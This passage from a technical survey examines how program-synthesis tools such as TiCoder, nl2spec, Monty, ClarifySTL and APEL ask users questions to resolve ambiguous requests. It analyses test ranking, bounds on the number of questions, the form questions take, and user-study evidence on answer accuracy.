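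Tests t1 and t2 tie because the score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger, regardless of which group passed. One program passes t1 and two fail it, while two pass t2 and one fails it. A PASS answer would leave one program for t1 and two for t2, and a FAIL answer would leave two for t1 and one for t2. Lahiri and colleagues note that an ideal ranking would choose t2, but computing that ranking requires knowing in advance which programs are wrong. If the three programs are equally likely to be right, each test leaves 5/3 programs on average, so the tie is fair without that knowledge.

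Breaking the tie by guessing the answer would favour t1, the worse choice here. In the simulation, the first test that TiCoder showed was correct for 61% of MBPP problems, which suggests guessing PASS.

The example also shows why the user's answers matter more than the final sorting in step 9. Before asking the user anything, TiCoder would rank c1 first because it passes all three tests. But two of those tests are wrong, and c1 passes them because it contains the same mistakes the model made in the tests.

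### Why UNDEFINED removes nothing

Some tests have no right answer. Lahiri and colleagues give the example of a test asserting that the square root of −4 is −2, when the function should only accept non-negative numbers. Another asserts that today is Sunday, which depends on the day it runs. A test may also be an unfinished line of code that Python cannot parse.

In the square-root case, UNDEFINED means the input violates the function's precondition. A correct program may then return anything or crash, so if TiCoder removed the programs that returned −2 or crashed, it might remove a correct one.

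Such questions still take up the user's time, and the ranking can put them first. Fakhoury and colleagues describe a function called `zero_count`, for which the top-ranked test checked that an empty list gives 0. Of 80 distinct programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder leaves crashes out of the score because it assumes they signal a violated precondition, so the test scored 8/11 = 0.73, the highest of any test. The reference program divides by zero on an empty list, so the simulated user answered UNDEFINED and the question eliminated no programs.

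This score is misleading even if we treat the empty list as a valid input. A PASS would have left the 8 programs that returned 0. But a FAIL removes only programs that return the rejected output, so it would have left 72 programs, the 11 that failed and the 61 that crashed. A score of 0.73 looks like a fairly even split, but the real split was 8 to 72. Because the score is a ratio that leaves out crashes, a test would get a perfect 1 if one program passed, one failed and 78 crashed.

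*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) avoids this problem. It scores a question by the smallest share of all remaining programs that any answer would eliminate, minus a penalty for questions that are hard to read. Before the penalty, the `zero_count` test would score at most 8/80, or 0.1. TiCoder could also treat the 61 crashes as a warning that the input is probably invalid and rank the test lower.

An UNDEFINED answer gives the system useful information, since a specification for `zero_count` should include the precondition that the list is not empty. TiCoder loses this information because it returns only approved tests and surviving programs.

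### Judging an output or supplying one

Fakhoury and colleagues describe two variants of the workflow. In TiCoder-PassFail, the user judges whether the test's proposed output is correct. In TiCoder-Output, if the user finds the proposed output wrong, they supply the correct one, o′, and the system removes every program c whose output c(i) on the test input i differs from o′.

A user who supplies the correct output can rule out many more programs than one who only answers FAIL. In his 2026 article, Lahiri uses a request to find the shared elements of two lists. The user rejects a test in which [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] give [2,2], and Lahiri concludes that the result should be a set, with no repeats. But the FAIL rules out only the output [2,2]. A program that compares every element of one list with every element of the other would find four matches and return [2,2,2,2], so the FAIL would not rule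 it out. Supplying [2] as the correct output would rule out that program, along with any program that crashes on these lists.

The two variants are equivalent for functions that return only True or False, such as the underscore example, because rejecting True is the same as supplying False.

Supplying outputs takes more work than judging them. Most people don't know the 100th prime number, though checking a proposed value is not much easier. Other tests have no simple output to type in. A stack, for example, returns the most recently added item first, so a test might add an item and then check that removing one gives the same item back. The user can judge that check as a whole, but would need to write code to supply an alternative. The same would apply to postconditions, which is why Lahiri and colleagues chose yes/no answers for their original system.

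TiCoder-Output, on the other hand, depends less on the model, which only has to find a useful input and can get the output wrong.

### How few yes/no questions can be enough

No ranking method can get below a certain number of questions. Suppose that N readings remain and each answer is PASS or FAIL. Each question divides the readings into two groups, and in the worst case the user's reading is in the larger one, which contains at least half of them. After k answers, at least N/2ᵏ readings remain. To be sure of getting down to one, the system needs N/2ᵏ ≤ 1, or

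k ≥ log₂ N.

Three readings therefore need two answers in the worst case, and five questions can separate at most 32 readings. An UNDEFINED answer doesn't change this limit, because it rules out no readings. N counts different behaviours, so 80 programs that express only four readings could take as few as two questions. The limit applies only to yes/no answers. If every reading gives a different output for the same list, one supplied output can identify the right reading, however many there are.

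Even with perfect ranking, the number of tests a user must answer can be far higher than log₂ N. Suppose one candidate for the underscore problem accepts only lowercase letters, and eight others each accept one additional character, such as a digit or a hyphen. Four yes/no answers could separate these nine readings if each test split the remaining ones roughly in half. But only the candidate that accepts a 7 accepts the string "a7_b", so rejecting that string rules out only that candidate. A string with two different extra characters separates none of them, because every candidate rejects it. A user who wants only lowercase letters therefore has to rule out the other eight candidates one at a time.

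Jha and Seshia relate this to the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a teacher who knows the answer may need to reveal before only one program fits. It is eight for the nine candidates. They prove that the teaching dimension is also a lower bound for a related method, in which an oracle keeps returning counterexamples to the synthesizer's current program. Better test selection cannot solve this problem, but asking whether the string may contain anything besides lowercase letters and the underscore would settle all eight doubts at once.

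### When some readings are more likely than others

The argument for even splits assumes that all candidates are equally likely to be right, an assumption Lahiri and colleagues state explicitly. Suppose instead that four readings have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Splitting them two and two always takes two questions. Asking about one reading at a time, most likely first, takes one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise. This lowers the average to 1.75 questions but raises the maximum to three.

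Which goal is better probably depends on the application. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) compared worst-case, average-case and random selection of questions on programs that include neural networks. Worst-case selection gave the best trade-off between the number of rounds and the computing time per round. This somewhat supports worst-case selection, although computing time matters less when the candidates are short Python functions.

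Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use a language model's probabilities to choose each question. They work from input-output examples, without a description in English. Their method groups programs that behave identically on a sample of inputs and adds up the probabilities of the programs in each group. It asks for the output on the most informative input, and stops once one group holds more than half the probability.

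If the user's reading starts with probability p of at most 1/2, and every answer is certain to carry at least γ bits, the number of questions is at most

⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1.

For eight equally likely readings and even splits, p is 1/8 and γ is 1, so the bound is three questions, or log₂ 8. If the model gives the user's reading a probability of only 1/1000 and γ is still 1, the bound rises to nine. A user who wants something unusual may therefore face more questions. The method can also stop too early for that user, because it returns the wrong class whenever a class more probable than the user's fits every answer so far. Chan and Cotterell find that poorly calibrated probabilities from the language model limit the method's accuracy.

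TiCoder scores tests by counting programs instead of readings, which can distort the ranking. Suppose that of 80 candidates for "remove duplicates", 35 keep the first copy of each number, 35 keep the last, and 10 drop repeated numbers entirely. On [1,2,3,2,4], 35 candidates pass the test with output [1,2,3,4] and 45 fail it, so it scores 35/45, or 0.78. The test with output [1,3,4] scores only 10/70, or 0.14. A user who wants repeated numbers dropped entirely would approve only the second test, but TiCoder shows the first one earlier because the model wrote so many programs that keep one copy.

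Neither system measures how much the answer matters to the user. Lahiri argues that a ranking should reflect how many bugs a specification is likely to prevent.

### A reading that no candidate expresses

TiCoder only removes programs from its initial sample, so the user's answers can't recover a reading that the sample doesn't contain. When GPT-4-turbo wrote 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 86.9% of the MBPP problems. For the other 13%, even a user who answered every question correctly could not have got a correct program.

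The user may at least find out that something is wrong. In the Orchid example, where the user requests the product of the digits but wants only the odd digits multiplied, every candidate would return 180 for 3526. A test with that output scores 0. If all the tests score 0, TiCoder still shows one of them, the user answers FAIL, and TiCoder removes every program. The empty list shows that the model misread the request. But if the candidates also disagree about something minor, such as how to treat the number 0, TiCoder shows tests about that first and may use up the question budget, leaving the user with a wrong program that fits all their answers.

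### Inputs that no test covers

Chan and Cotterell note that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs, which can differ on every other input. The solver-based method deals with this by restricting the programs it considers and then proving that only one behaviour is left. TiCoder does not prove this, so the programs it keeps may still differ on untested inputs.

Even a single surviving candidate can contain choices that nobody made deliberately. A Python program for the underscore problem might search for the pattern `^[a-z]+_[a-z]+$`. It would accept "aa_bb" and reject "aa_bb_cc", as the user wants. But it would also accept "aa_bb" followed by a line break, because `$` in Python matches just before a final line break as well as at the end of the string. If no test includes a line break, the user never gets to decide whether that is acceptable.

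When the system draws its inputs at random, it can put a limit on this risk. For a sample of M inputs, Chan and Cotterell show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program f that agrees with the right one on the whole sample is wrong on at most a share

(ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / M

of inputs from the same source, where p(f) is the probability that the language model gave f at the start. With M = 100, p(f) = 1/1000 and δ = 0.05, that is about 10%. The system still has to identify the right class of programs, but the user only has to supply outputs for the inputs that the method asks about. A larger sample lowers the possible error. It may also split the programs into more classes and so require more questions.

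The bound doesn't apply to TiCoder, because a language model writes its test inputs and they are not a random sample of what the program will encounter. The bound also gives little assurance about rare cases. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand is well within a 10% error limit, and in a medical device or a payment system that one input may be the most important.

### The cost of sampling large programs

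Running 50 tests on 100 programs takes 5,000 runs for each problem in the experiments, not counting the rewritten tests. That is practical for functions of a few lines, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that running the tests may not scale to more complex code. In 2026 Lahiri described the same problem with sampling, which "becomes expensive for large code blocks or multi-function tasks". He called for methods that decide what to ask without listing so many possible programs.

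The number of questions grows much more slowly than the number of programs the model has to write. Suppose a task has five functions, each with two equally likely, independent readings. Five well-chosen yes/no questions could separate the 2⁵ = 32 combinations. But if the model writes all five functions together each time, it would have to write about 130 complete programs on average to produce every combination at least once. Ten such functions would require ten questions, but nearly 7,700 programs on average.

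## Choosing the form of the question: examples, partial formulas or plain language

Every question TiCoder asks is a test, with an input and an output, that the user accepts or rejects. When the target is a logical formula, the system can choose between showing the user part of the formula, showing a concrete case that two formulas treat differently, and asking a question in plain English. These forms differ in what the user has to understand and in how much ambiguity one answer resolves.

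An expert wrote the sentence "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" for an experiment on linear temporal logic (LTL), which specifies what must be true over a sequence of steps. In LTL, G means "at this step and every later one" and X means "at the next step". The expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), where ∨ is "or", which requires b at the same step as a or the next. A language model translated the sentence as G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps after a. Two more readings seem at least as natural. The table shows how all four apply to two short sequences in which a holds only at step 0.

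| Reading | What must follow a | b only at step 1 | b only at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now or at the next step | b ∨ X b | Accepts | Rejects |
| Exactly two steps later | X X b | Rejects | Accepts |
| At both of the next two steps | X b ∧ X X b | Rejects | Rejects |
| At one or both of the next two steps | X b ∨ X X b | Accepts | Accepts |

Each row has a different pattern, so two yes/no judgements, the minimum for four readings, identify the one the user meant. A question in English that listed all four could identify it in one answer, but only if the user's reading was on the list. Editing the formula also takes one step and works even for a reading missing from the system's list, but the user has to know what X and ∨ mean.

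### How well people read temporal logic

Siu and colleagues (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, concluded that temporal logic specifications are not inherently human-interpretable, although formal methods researchers have often assumed that people can check a specification by reading it. In the study, formal methods experts and people with no such training used these specifications to judge a system's safety (whether it would avoid what is forbidden) and liveness (whether it would eventually do what is required). The experts also overestimated how interpretable the specifications were, which is a problem for any system that ends by asking an expert to approve a formula.

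Writing formulas is hard too. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman and colleagues found that people made many errors when translating English into LTL, unlike on the study's two other kinds of question. People can also write a correct formula while misunderstanding LTL. Greenman and colleagues give the example (x U y) ∧ F y, in which F y adds nothing because x U y already requires y to happen eventually. Someone who writes it probably believes that U allows y never to happen. Some participants normally worked with a tool that could check what a formula means, and Greenman and colleagues note that access to it might have reduced the errors.

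Having a model write the formula therefore spares the user the task people did worst at in that study, but the user still has to find out whether the model wrote the right one.

### Correcting a formula piece by piece

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) lets the user correct a formula in pieces. A language model translates a sentence into a formula and lists which fragment of the formula corresponds to which words. One example requirement involves two grants, each giving one process access to a shared resource, and states that at every step, grants 0 and 1 must not both be active until permission is given. The tool returned G((¬(g0 ∧ g1)) U a), where a stands for permission, and paired ¬(g0 ∧ g1) with the words "do not hold at the same time" from the original sentence. The user can check that pair without working through the rest of the formula.

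The tool queries the model several times (three in the experiments) and shows the most frequent version of each fragment with a confidence score and a drop-down menu of alternatives. When the user adds, edits or deletes a pair, the tool puts the corrected list into the next prompt and the model writes a new formula, until the user approves the whole formula. For the sentence about the next two steps, changing one fragment from X X b to b ∨ X b produced the formula the expert had meant.

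Five experts supplied 36 sentences they expected to be hard to translate. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, translated 16 of them (44.4%) as the expert intended. Editing raised the total to 31 (86.1%), and the 15 sentences it fixed took 1.86 rounds on average. The researchers apparently did the editing themselves and had access to the experts' formulas, so the result shows what correct edits can achieve but not whether ordinary users would make them. Some edits also corrected Codex's mistakes rather than clarifying intent. For example, Codex translated the clear sentence "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), which requires both a and b to hold at every step.

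The starting figure is now mostly of historical interest. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) prompted newer models with five worked examples, and the models got an average of 87.5% right on a filtered set of these sentences. Codex reached about the same accuracy in 2023 with a person correcting it.

### When every fragment is right and the formula is wrong

Cosler and colleagues treat the grant formula as a correct translation, and the pair for "do not hold at the same time" is right. But ¬(g0 ∧ g1) U a requires permission to arrive eventually, and G repeats that requirement at every step, so permission must keep arriving forever. A system that never gave permission and never issued both grants together would violate the formula, though many readers would say it did exactly what the sentence asks. This mismatch comes from combining G and U, so a user who checks only the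 pairs is unlikely to notice it.

Grouping can cause the same trouble. A worked example in nl2spec's prompt to the model translates "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g" as G r → F g. It pairs "every" with G, "followed by" with → and "eventually" with F, and each pair looks reasonable. By the usual convention, however, G applies only to the r directly after it, so the formula means that if there is a request at every step, a grant must come at some point. One request that never received a grant would not violate it. The correct translation is G(r → F g).

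A user may also worry about a grouping that makes no difference. The paper's main example of unclear grouping is "a holds until b holds or always a holds". The expert meant (a U b) ∨ G a, which the user can enforce by adding parentheses to a fragment. The other grouping, a U (b ∨ G a), is equivalent, because if a holds up to some point and always holds from then on, it holds throughout, which is G a. A system that looked for a sequence of events distinguishing the two formulas before asking the user would find none, so it would not ask.

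The model may also fail to combine good fragments into a correct formula. Cosler and colleagues took 11 sentences that Codex had translated correctly but Bloom, an open model, had not. When they gave Bloom the fragments from Codex, it translated only four of the 11 correctly.

### Judging a concrete case

A concrete case shows the effect of the whole formula, so the user doesn't need to know how its parts combine. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) uses such cases in Monty, a system that writes assertions about Java methods. One such method is `add`, which inserts an element into a list at a given index. Its requirement, in English, is that after an insertion at a valid index, the list holds the new element at that index.

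Monty asks the user a question only after filtering candidate assertions. A model writes five candidates, and the system checks whether each one compiles, runs without crashing, and holds on automatically generated runs of the method. A language model also describes each candidate in English and scores how well the clauses match those of the original requirement. Monty discards candidates with an average score below 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. It then keeps the best-scoring candidate that passed the checks on generated runs and the best-scoring one that failed. It keeps a failed candidate because the user may be writing assertions to find bugs, and a faithful assertion should fail on faulty code.

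For `add`, the two remaining candidates differ when the inserted element is null, Java's value for "no object". One compares elements in a way that works for null, and the other crashes. Asking about this one case is enough to choose between them, but the choice probably doesn't need a person, since hardly anyone wants an assertion that crashes. The paper's example "x is positive" makes a better question. People use the phrase to mean either x > 0 or x ≥ 0, and asking about x = 0 would show which one they mean.

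Monty never compares two candidates that both passed. If the code satisfies two readings of a requirement, Monty returns the one with the higher score and doesn't tell the user about the other.

Liu and colleagues simulated the user with the known correct formula, so no person answered questions in the evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the 416 requirements in the main test from the formulas.

| Model | First candidate correct | Monty's result correct | Correct when Monty returned a formula |
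|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss | 85.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 75.0% | 75.7% | 91.6% |

The last column is higher because Monty can return nothing when no candidate scores well enough. With Qwen2.5-Coder, it returned nothing for about 70 of the 416 requirements.

Questions contributed little to these figures. With each model, Monty asked a question and had at least one correct formula out of two in only nine tasks. It ended with a correct formula in all nine with GPT-oss and in seven with Qwen2.5-Coder. Since the simulated user had the correct formula, the two failures presumably came from how the system produced or used the case. Of 39 requirements that one of the researchers wrote by hand, only one met both conditions. Sentences written to describe an existing formula are probably clearer than those a user writes before any formula exists, so questions may matter more in practice.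 Liu and colleagues say that a larger study may be needed to show how often they do.

### Writing a question in plain language

Users can answer a plain-language question without knowing formal logic, but the system has to work out what to ask. When ClarifySTL's detector flags a requirement as ambiguous, the system samples several STL formulas for it and translates each one back into English. It uses fixed wording for every symbol so a difference in style doesn't look like a difference in meaning. GPT-4o compares these sentences with the original, reports where they diverge, and writes a question about those points only. In the paper's example, the requirement is that signal x2 will decrease "for the next 30 seconds", and the system asks when the 30 seconds begin.

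Fang and colleagues had the questions rated by three graduate students who each had at least two years' experience writing STL. The students rated a question as correct if it identified the unclear part of the requirement, and as clear if it was easy to understand and act on.

| Who or what wrote the question | Correct | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 45.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o, after comparing formulas | 67.1% | 85.6% |
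| GPT-4o, after comparing the English translations | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Computer science students with basic STL training | 76.6% | 86.2% |

The third row is ClarifySTL's method. Its improvement over the second row suggests that GPT-4o, like the people in the reading studies, has trouble interpreting the difference between two formulas. With DeepSeek-V3 in place of GPT-4o, the method had the same correctness and 91.4% clarity.

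Translating the formulas back into English introduces errors. Two annotators with STL experience judged 95.2% of GPT-4o's translations to be faithful, so about one in 20 could make the formulas seem to differ when they do not, or hide a real difference. Liu and colleagues tried a related check in an early version of Monty, which asked whether the back-translation was equivalent to the original. They dropped it because the models were too sensitive to differences in phrasing.

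The wording of questions also affects how many the user has to answer. Fang and colleagues had ten people with at least three years of STL experience answer the system's questions, and the full system took an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement. The average rose to 6.0 rounds when simple prompting replaced the part that writes questions about ambiguity, and to 6.5 when it replaced the part that writes questions about vagueness. Both the raters and the people who answered knew STL, so it is still unknown whether an engineer without that training would find the questions equally clear.

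### When the answer does not reach the formula

In the worked example, the user replies that the 30 seconds start the first time signal x1 exceeds 0.2. The system rewrites the requirement accordingly and produces the formula F[10,150](x1 > 0.2) → G[0,30](x2 < 0.5). Both time windows count from second 0. If x1 first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula restricts x2 during seconds 0 to 30, although the user meant seconds 100 to 130. The question was good and the user answered it clearly, but the answer had no effect on the formula, and a user who sees only the English version cannot notice this.

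*VISPEC* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015), an older tool, shows this difference in graphs. It lets people without training in logic draw on graphs of signals to build formulas in metric temporal logic, which also puts time windows on "always" and "eventually". The user chooses an option such as "always" or "at least once", fills in the times in a sentence with blanks, and picks one of several signal shapes that the tool draws. If the user places a second graph below the first, its time window counts from second 0. If the user attaches it to the first graph, the window starts whenever the first graph's condition is true, which is closer to what the ClarifySTL user needed.

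In a usability study, people with no experience of requirements and experienced people from industry both defined requirements accurately with VISPEC. Hoxha and colleagues did not have either group write the same formulas by hand, so the study doesn't show how much the graphs helped. They assumed that the inexperienced group could not write them, and left the question open for the industry group. The tool also covers only part of the logic, because its designers found that it became harder to use as it became more expressive. A graph can also mislead, because it shows only one signal that meets the requirement. If the requirement is that engine speed stays under 4,000 rpm, for example, a signal of any other shape below that line would also meet it.

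### Letting a model judge the cases

If a system can find cases on which its formulas disagree, a language model could judge those cases instead of the user. Saha and colleagues' NeuroSTAR does this for a version of LTL with finite sequences. Two language models each translate the same sentence at a low and a high level of randomness, producing four formulas. The system converts every formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence step by step and accepts or rejects it. It combines the automata to find sequences that only one formula accepts, and sequences that this formula rejects but another accepts. A language model then decides whether each sequence fits the original sentence. The generators receive these verdicts and all four formulas and try again, until the verdicts require few changes and at least two formulas nearly agree.

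Judging one sequence is easier than writing a formula, for a model as well as for a person. Many disagreements come from the generators' mistakes, which the user shouldn't have to deal with. When Saha and colleagues checked formulas for 106 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, they found it difficult and slow to compare a formula with the text. Instead, they looked at one short sequence that the formula rejected and asked whether it also broke the law. Two of the researchers judged each sequence, and a third joined them if they disagreed. For 89 sections (83.9%), the majority judged that the sequence broke the law.

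They describe this as a necessary condition for a correct formula, and one of their examples shows how much it can miss. The law requires drivers to pull over and stop when an emergency vehicle approaches, and to stay there until it has passed. The formula only requires them to do so eventually, so it accepts a driver who keeps going until the emergency vehicle has passed and then stops at the roadside. Of accepted and rejected sequences, only an accepted one could have revealed this error.

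The stronger objection concerns genuinely ambiguous sentences. One of the benchmark's instructions for a robot is "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. This could mean that the robot must not pass through AP2 on its way to AP1 (the strict reading) or that it may (the loose reading). Saha and colleagues prefer the strict reading because they assume the writer included "first" for a reason, but the benchmark's answers consistently follow the loose one. The researchers tested NeuroSTAR on two collections containing such sentences, then again with those sentences removed.

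| Accuracy | With two-way sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions, NeuroSTAR | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| Robot instructions, prompting alone | 86.2% | 93.4% |
| Synthetic sentences, NeuroSTAR | 75.8% | 100% |
| Synthetic sentences, prompting alone | 76.5% | 97.4% |

For the synthetic sentences, these percentages correspond to 72 correct out of 95 and 49 out of 49. If the results on the shared sentences stayed the same, NeuroSTAR matched the intended answer on 23 of the 46 sentences with two readings, no better than chance. AdaRule, an earlier method that learns from training examples, got about 35 of the 46 right by the same calculation. Its training examples showed how the people who made the collection usually resolved such sentences, which could not be learned from the sentences themselves.

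The judge has the same text as the generators, so it can tell which readings the wording allows but not which one the writer meant. When all four formulas agree, the system accepts them without using the judge, even if they share a mistake. NeuroSTAR is therefore better described as interpreting the request than as clarifying the user's intent. Its method could still be used before questioning the user, with a model rejecting the sequences that clearly contradict the sentence. The user would then only have to judge the rest, such as those in which the robot passes through AP2 first.

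### The forms compared

None of these studies tested several forms of question with the same people and the same requirements, so we can compare what it takes to answer each form more confidently than how well each form works.

| Form | What the user must understand | What one answer settles | Who answered in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment of a formula (nl2spec) | The logical symbols and how fragments combine | One phrase, even if the system missed the right reading | Apparently the researchers |
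| Concrete case (Monty) | What should happen in one situation | Which of two formulas to keep | A simulated user with the correct formula |
| Plain-language question (ClarifySTL) | The requirement and the options in the question | One unclear phrase, if the system translates the answer correctly | Ten people trained in STL |
| Graphs and blanks (VISPEC) | Signals and time windows on a graph | One operator, time window or threshold | Students and people from industry |
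| Cases judged by a model (NeuroSTAR) | Nothing | Whether the wording allows one sequence | A language model |

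## How accurately people answer, and what it costs them

Most of the methods described so far assume that the user's answers are correct. This assumption is less safe the more often people answer wrongly, and only studies with real people can show how often they do.

### The TiCoder user study

In 2024, Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder's questions on 15 people who program in Python. Six worked in industry and nine in academia, and 11 had used Python for more than five years. (Lahiri's 2026 article calls all 15 professional developers. It also says that most of them preferred TiCoder, which the original paper does not report.)

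Each participant did three short tasks from MBPP, with up to 15 minutes for each. LowerUnderscore was the underscore problem, FirstMissing was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and MaxProduct was to find the largest product of neighbouring numbers that increase. For each task, participants saw up to five finished programs and had to say which one, if any, was correct. GPT-3.5 wrote four of the programs, all wrong, and the fifth was MBPP's own solution.

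The participants used a different assistant for each task. Assistant 1 showed all five programs immediately. Assistant 2 first showed two tests and asked whether each should pass. Assistant 3 showed the same tests without their outputs and asked the participant to supply the outputs. Assistants 2 and 3 then removed the programs that contradicted the answers and showed the rest. The researchers used a Latin square, a schedule that pairs each assistant with each task equally often, so that no assistant got more of the easy tasks.

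| Average | No tests | Judging outputs | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct program | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Mental demand (0–20) | 12.5 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Effort (0–20) | 11.0 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

People who judged outputs chose the correct program significantly more often than people who saw no tests (p = 0.001). The rate for people who supplied outputs was 64%, which is not significantly different from the 40% for people who saw no tests. Cognitive load, mental demand and effort were significantly lower with both kinds of test, but the differences in time and confidence could be due to chance.

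The schedule does not seem to have produced exactly 15 results per assistant. An average of 84% is impossible with 15 results, because 12 correct choices would make 80% and 13 would make 87%. The reported averages fit 15, 13 and 17 results, which would mean 6, 11 and 11 correct choices respectively. The statistical analysis allows for differences between people and tasks, so the imbalance probably did little harm, but the samples are very small.

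### What could explain the improvement

Fakhoury and colleagues knew which programs were wrong and picked tests that would rule out one or two of them. A participant who answered correctly therefore always had three or four programs left. In ordinary use, a test may not rule out any programs, as happened with the empty list for `zero_count`.

Someone guessing at random has a 20% chance of picking the right program from five, 25% from four and 33% from three. Shortening the list therefore improves a random guess by at most 13 points, while the measured gain from judging outputs was 44 points. Some of the rest may come from the tests, which give people an example for understanding the task and checking the programs. The study can't separate the effect of the tests from that of the shorter list, because no group saw the tests with all five programs still on the list.

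A few observations suggest that the tests did help. On MaxProduct, people without tests had trouble asking the researchers what "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant until they made up an example, while people with tests could point to one. On LowerUnderscore, three people without tests chose wrong programs. One ran none of the programs, and the other two wrote tests that missed the bug. If examples alone bring most of the benefit, a tool could show a few good ones beside the code and keep every program on the list, so that it never removes the right one.

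The study is also weaker evidence about clarification than its results suggest. Fakhoury and colleagues wanted to approximate a user who clearly understands what they want, so participants could ask the researchers about anything unclear, and their version of the underscore problem removed the original ambiguity by asking for "two sequences" and "a single underscore". The 84% therefore measures how well people match programs to a clear description, not how well questions reveal what a request omitted. Participants also couldn't edit the request or the programs, although programmers often do this when a suggestion is not quite right.

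### A list that starts at 1

The FirstMissing task was to find the smallest missing number "from a sorted list of integers, starting from 0". One test used the list [1,2,4,6], for which the correct answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the output 0 accepted it. Of the people who had to supply the output, half wrote 0 and half wrote 3, the first gap inside the list.

The group that supplied outputs on this task probably had six members, so "half" means three people. If the form of the question made no difference, all three mistakes would still fall in that group about one time in seven, so the result suggests that the form matters but doesn't establish it.

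Some of the people who accepted 0 would presumably have written 3 if they had worked out the answer themselves, and seeing 0 reminded them where to start counting. The suggestion helped because it was correct. If the model had proposed 3, its suggestion might have led them to approve a wrong test, and Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people may not always catch such a mistake.

The study includes wrong outputs, but they are easy to spot. Both tests for LowerUnderscore incorrectly required True, for example for "Hello_world", where the capital H conflicts with a rule about lowercase letters. Everyone who judged these tests rejected them, although one of the five people who had to supply the output wrote True. It is much harder to notice that 3 is wrong for [1,2,4,6], because 3 really is missing from the list. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), which studies whether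 business users can detect flaws in AI-written data analysis, cites evidence that explanations make people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations are wrong. A proposed output may have a similar effect. Showing 0 to one group and 3 to another would test this.

### How one wrong answer removes the right program

When a participant writes 3 for [1,2,4,6], the assistant keeps only the programs that return 3 and discards the correct one, which returns 0. Any programs that remain share the participant's mistake, so looking through them is unlikely to reveal it. The participant can still say that none of the programs is correct, but has no reason to while believing the answer is 3. TiCoder would also keep the mistaken test. If somebody later corrected the function, this test would fail and make the correction look like a bug.

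Four of the six failures with Assistant 3 appear to have begun with a wrong answer to a test. They match the one wrong answer on LowerUnderscore and the three on FirstMissing. The other two failures were on MaxProduct, where everyone answered the tests correctly but two people then chose a wrong program.

Each additional question is another chance for a wrong answer to remove the right program. If each answer is correct with probability r, independently of the others, the right program remains after k questions with probability rᵏ. Someone who answers 95% of questions correctly would keep it through five questions about 77% of the time, and someone who answers 90% correctly would keep it about 59% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster on the hardest questions, which makes the loss smaller than the formula predicts.

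The assistants in the study don't seem to have let people skip a test. Skipping would have let people who were unsure avoid guessing, but it wouldn't have helped people who were sure of a wrong answer, as those who wrote 3 may well have been.

The people who wrote 3 may also have read the task differently rather than made a mistake. "Starting from 0" could describe where to begin the search, or it could describe the list, in which case [1,2,4,6] is not a valid input. The study rightly treats MBPP's solution as correct, because the participants were doing an assigned task. With a real request, a user who writes 3 may want 3, and then the system should remove the program that returns 0. A single answer can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference, but a second question about a similar list, such as [5,6], might, since a user who only wants gaps inside the list would find nothing missing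 there.

### Treating an answer as evidence

Instead of removing programs that contradict an answer, a system can lower their probability. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) did this in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, with 11 university students from outside computer science who had never used SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Codex wrote candidate SQL queries for 240 requests such as "How old is the youngest person". For each request, their system, APEL, looked for a very small database on which the candidates gave different results. It showed the student the request, the database and up to six results, and the student chose the right one or "none of the above".

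The students chose correctly 72% of the time. APEL combined their choices with Codex's initial probabilities using Bayes' theorem:

p(s | r) ∝ p(s) · p(r | s(i))

Here, s is a candidate query, i is the database shown, s(i) is the query's result on that database, and r is the student's choice. The last factor is the probability that a student would choose r if s(i) were the right result. To choose questions during the sessions, the researchers assumed that a student knew the right result 70% of the time and otherwise picked an option at random. Afterwards, they estimated a separate error rate for each student and each subject area from how well the answers agreed with one another and with Codex.

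In the FirstMissing case, suppose that the system assigns probabilities of 0.8 to the reading with output 0 and 0.2 to the reading with output 3, and makes the same 70% assumption. With two options, an answer is then right 85% of the time, counting lucky guesses. If the correct output is 0 but the user answers 3, the probability of the correct reading falls to 0.8 × 0.15 / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85), or about 0.41, which puts it behind the other reading. If the next answer favours the correct reading, its probability returns to 0.8, whereas under TiCoder's rule it would have stayed at zero.

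Zhong and colleagues compared the two approaches on the share of requests for which the top query was correct.

| Difficulty of the request | Codex alone | One student's answers eliminate queries | Several students' answers, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 75% | 83% |
| Medium | 65% | 71% | 80% |
| Hard | 43% | 65% | 73% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 49% | 47% |
| All | 59% | 67% | 75% |

On the easy requests, eliminating queries based on one student's answers did slightly worse than asking nothing. Codex was already right more than three-quarters of the time, so there were more correct choices for a mistaken answer to overturn than wrong ones to fix. On hard requests, the same procedure gained 22 points. This suggests that a system should ask less when it has good reason to trust its first choice, even if the user's time is not a concern.

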